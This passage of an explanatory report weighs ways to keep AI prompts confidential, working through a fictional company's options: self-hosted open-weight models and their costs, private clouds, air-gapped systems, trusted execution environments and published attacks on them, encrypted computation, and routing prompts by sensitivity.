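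The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Barry ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for such work, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested two slightly older models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that they were four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

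Prompts about weaknesses in its own servers are among those Brackwell would most like to keep in-house. But if it looks for those weaknesses with a self-hosted model, it might miss a flaw that an attacker could find with a newer closed model.

### What the hardware costs

A model's parameters have to fit in fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. That is about 11 times the 128 gigabytes in a well-equipped desktop machine for AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, and Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the download size of either model as 1.56 terabytes.

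| Hardware | Price | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop machine with 128 GB | $3,500 to $7,901 | Small and medium-sized models |
| Server with eight Nvidia B300 processors | About $550,000 | Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro for a limited number of users |
| 64 or more processors | About 17 million yuan, or $2.4 million | The configuration Moonshot recommends for K3 |

The desktop prices come from Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which checked manufacturers' American stores on November 28. Memory shortages have made such machines more expensive. Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 128 GB desktop rose from close to $4,000 in September to $6,995 in October. The estimate for 64 processors comes from 快刀青衣's *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (2026), which adds that they would draw nearly 45 kilowatts.

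A desktop machine can run the small model that masks prompts before they leave the company, but not one that can replace a leading model. *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), from aistack, a benchmarking project at the Belgian research institute imec, compared models on 64 programming tasks. A model small enough for one processor solved about a third of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model, solved 40 of them. Kimi K3, running on eight B300 GPUs, solved 86.4%, but it may have seen some of the tasks in training, and it took about eight times as long as Claude Opus 4.8.

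### When self-hosting saves money

Wickham (2026), in *How much do tokens really cost?*, estimated that a $550,000 server costs around $23,000 a month in total, including a three-year loan, data center space and electricity. He calls the analysis crude and used Claude to find some of the costs. Several hosts sell access to Kimi K3 at prices that work out to $1.13 per million tokens for a coding agent, assuming 20 input tokens per output token and 95% of input read from a cache at a discount.

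The volume at which the server costs the same as buying access is:

*Tokens per day = monthly server cost / (30 × price per token)*

With Wickham's figures, this is about 680 million tokens a day. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Price per million tokens | Break-even volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on one server | $1.13 | 680 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on one server | About $0.75 | 1.0 billion |
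| Kimi K3.1 Pro on two servers | About $0.75 | 2.0 billion |

Kimi K3.1 Pro's price comes from Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), which reports $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3. The calculation assumes that the discounted price for cached input also fell by a third. It includes a second server because, as the cloud consultancy DoiT points out, a company with only one loses its assistant whenever the server restarts. DoiT would also add part of an engineer's salary, which would raise the volume further.

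At the K3 prices and with the same share of cached input, Lind's request about the failed export would cost about 1.2 cents. A single server would have to replace about 66,000 such requests a day to cover its cost. The larger company in the previous section, which sent 50,000 prompts a day, would not send enough to justify the expense if its prompts were like Lind's.

It is also unclear whether one server could handle the load. Wickham assumes 48,000 tokens a second, based on measurements in *Running Kimi K3 on B300* by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. At that speed, 680 million tokens would use only a sixth of the server's capacity. But aistack measured 122 tokens a second with 16 coding sessions running at once. The two figures probably measure different things, since the larger appears to include input and the smaller only output. Even so, if aistack's server ran day and night, it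 would produce only about a third of the output in 680 million tokens, and on those figures self-hosting K3 would never pay for itself.

Servers for internal developer tools average 15% to 22% use, according to aistack, because staff are busiest in the afternoon and mostly absent at night. It advises organizations not to expect savings from buying processors, and considers data that can't leave the building a better reason to buy them.

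If Brackwell now spends $2,000 a month on AI, keeping its prompts confidential by running its own server would cost about $250,000 more a year. That could be worthwhile if it prevented a leak that would raise the price Brackwell pays for Tarnbrook from £44 million to £47 million. A $5,000 desktop used only by the people working on the purchase might prevent the same leak, if they could manage with a weaker model.

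### Private clouds and disconnected networks

A company that doesn't want to own a server can rent one. Wickham puts the price at about $4 an hour for each of the eight processors, or about $23,000 a month for all eight running continuously. Cloud companies sell versions of this as a *private tenancy*, with machines or a section of the network reserved for one customer.

If Brackwell runs an open-weight model there, neither the model's developer nor a router receives its prompts. The cloud company still controls the building, the hardware and usually the software that separates one customer from another. One of its employees with enough access could read the prompts while the model processed them, and a government could serve an order on the company. Reserving a network connection for Brackwell keeps its traffic off the public internet but changes none of this.

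Governments with secret data go further and disconnect the system from all outside networks. In 2024 Microsoft installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. Cosine, which sells AI coding tools, estimates that a server for a disconnected site costs about £167,000 a year. It assumes that a server can support about 16 people at once and that each developer actively uses it 13% to 20% of the time. One server could then serve roughly 80 to 120 developers if their use were spread evenly, and fewer if many of them used it at the same time.

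Running a model on disconnected hardware keeps prompts from network observers and outside providers, but not from insiders. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both copied secret documents from government networks that were separate from the public internet. A complete prompt log on a disconnected system would give a person in their position a summary of what colleagues were working on.

The US Defense Department has a written rule for matching data to systems. Its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* sets four impact levels:

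| Level | Most sensitive data allowed |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information cleared for the public and other low-risk unclassified data |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel or export-controlled data |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff that began with Google's Gemini, and approved it for Level 5 data. An officer may therefore ask it about a controlled maintenance manual but not a Secret plan. Top Secret data needs a separate system outside these levels.

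A rule like this sorts data one item at a time, so it can miss what the items reveal together. American classification policy recognizes this aggregation problem, and Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. A log on a Level 5 system could in principle become too sensitive for that system even though every prompt in it was allowed.

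### How a sealed server works

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and stops other software on the machine from reading it. With a TEE, Brackwell could use someone else's server without having to trust the people who run it. *Attestation* is cryptographic evidence of which software the TEE is running.

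Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for the company's phones and laptops. If Lind asked a Mac to summarize a long document, and the Mac needed help from Apple's servers, the process would work roughly like this:

1. Apple publishes a fingerprint of each version of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change.
2. Each server produces an attestation, signed with a key held in its hardware, which contains the fingerprint of its software and a public encryption key.
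3. The Mac checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the public log. If either check fails, it doesn't use that server.
4. The Mac encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can open it. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides Lind's network address from Apple.
5. The server decrypts the request inside the protected area, runs the model, encrypts the answer and deletes the request.

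Apple's other machines pass the request along but see only ciphertext. An observer still sees the packet sizes and timing discussed earlier.

A sealed server offers stronger protection than a contract for zero data retention, because Lind's computer checks the server before sending anything. MiniMax's security system could extract links from prompts marked for no retention because nothing technical prevented it. On a sealed server, such a system would have to be part of the software, so the software's fingerprint would cover it.

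Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version logs prompts, it will still pass every check. Someone has to examine the software itself, and Apple makes its server software available to outside researchers for this purpose. Most customers will have to rely on those researchers.

The attestation check also protects only the party that performs it. Phala, the host where an attacker took over a server without its full protections, specializes in TEEs. If customers' software had required a valid attestation from that server, the software would probably have sent it nothing. But the affected requests came through OpenRouter, so the customers' software never connected to the server directly. Brackwell would need to connect directly to the sealed server or use a sealed router that its software can check.

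Sealing doesn't have to make a model much slower or more expensive. In a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, some of whom worked for Phala, confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 processors slowed typical requests to language models by less than 7%. In Wickham's list of prices for Kimi K3, Phala charges $0.96 per million tokens for coding-agent use, less than the $1.13 that several ordinary hosts charge. A buyer should confirm that the model at that price runs on a sealed server.

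### Attacks on the memory of sealed servers

In 2025 three groups of academic researchers broke the protection of common TEEs by attaching a device between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypt everything that passes along this connection, but to save time they always encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way, which leaves patterns.

| Attack | Hardware attacked | Equipment | What it showed |
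|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | An attacker could read protected memory on Intel's system and hide a change to the software on AMD's |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attacker could extract the key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An attacker could extract such keys from current systems and use them to undermine Nvidia's protected processors too |

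All three attacks require physical access to a server, and TEE.fail also requires administrator control of the server's operating system. A thief working over the internet has neither, but a data center employee or someone who could tamper with the machine before delivery might have both.

Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix. Nvidia likewise pointed to the need for physical security around the servers. These replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but they weaken the selling point that customers don't have to trust the operator, since the operator controls physical access to the servers.

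Guards at a data center can't stop an attacker from buying a server, extracting its signing key at home and using the key to sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer. Lind's software would accept the valid signature and encrypt the prompt for that unprotected computer. The home-based resellers that Dragos found would have enough time and privacy to do this. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting only servers that a known company has registered as being in its own data centers.

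None of the three attacks targeted Apple's chips, so they don't directly show a weakness in Private Cloud Compute. Sealed servers also still help, because a provider's support staff, a thief with a stolen password and an authority that asks for stored text would all get nothing useful from a working TEE. For Brackwell, those are most of the likely readers, but a TEE might not stop a foreign intelligence service that could send someone into the data center.

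### Computing on encrypted text

In principle, a server can process text it can't read. Suppose Brackwell wants an outside computer to add £44 million and £3 million without learning either number. Working in millions, Brackwell adds a secret 812 to the first and a secret 509 to the second, and sends 856 and 512. The computer returns 1,368. Brackwell subtracts its two secret numbers and gets 47.

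*Homomorphic encryption* extends this idea to multiplication, and so to the calculations in a language model. It would protect a prompt even from someone with a device attached to the server's memory, because the server never holds the key. But each multiplication takes far more computation, and some steps in a language model have to be approximated.

*Cachemir* (2026) reports that encrypted generation with Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, takes just under 100 seconds per token on a graphics processor. At that speed, the 236-token answer to Lind would take about six and a half hours, not counting the time to process the prompt. SemiAnalysis uses 50 tokens a second as its standard speed for Kimi K3, a much larger model, and at that rate the same answer takes about five seconds. The encrypted version is therefore about 5,000 times slower, with a far weaker model.

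Another approach, *secure multiparty computation*, splits the encrypted work among several servers whose operators must not cooperate to recover the text. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) took about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. Later systems may be faster, but none is close to running a coding agent.

Encrypted computation is already useful for smaller jobs. Apple uses homomorphic encryption to look up callers' phone numbers on a server without revealing the numbers to it. Brackwell might one day check names against a supplier's database this way, but it can't use the method to draft a contract.

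### Routing by sensitivity

No option is best for every prompt, so many companies will want to use several. Brackwell could run a small model on its own machine for the Tarnbrook purchase, rent a sealed server for personnel matters and send everything else to a leading closed model. It would have to sort the prompts with software on its own network, because asking an outside model whether a prompt is too secret to send would mean sending it the prompt.

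The software will make mistakes. If Brackwell sends 1,000 prompts a day, 20 of them sensitive, and the software catches 95% of the sensitive ones, it will send one a day to the ordinary provider, or about 30 over the six weeks of the Tarnbrook project. Like a filter, it would also tend to miss the four merger questions. Brackwell can avoid this by assigning routes by project, so that once someone joins the purchase team, all of that person's prompts about the purchase stay in the building, including the routine ones.

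The choice of route can also mark a prompt as sensitive. In the example, 2% of prompts are sensitive. Suppose the software sends 95% of those to the sealed server, along with 1% of ordinary prompts that it misjudges. An observer who can't read anything but can see which server Brackwell contacts could calculate:

*Share of sealed prompts that are sensitive = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01)*

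Seeing the route raises the observer's estimate from 2% to 66%. If the legal department suddenly sends much more traffic to the sealed server, the observer may conclude that something important has started.

Brackwell can hide the signal by also sending some ordinary prompts to the sealed server. If it sends 30% of them, only about 6% of the prompts on that server are sensitive, but the server has to handle about 31% of all prompts instead of 3%. The proportion has to stay steady, because adding ordinary prompts only during a takeover would create a new signal.

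Running the model on the organization's own hardware largely prevents outside observers from seeing when its lawyers switch to a private route for sensitive work, although a provider may notice that their usual questions have stopped. The safest arrangement is for the legal department to use the private route year-round for all its work, including routine translations. The choice of route then shows only that a prompt came from a lawyer.
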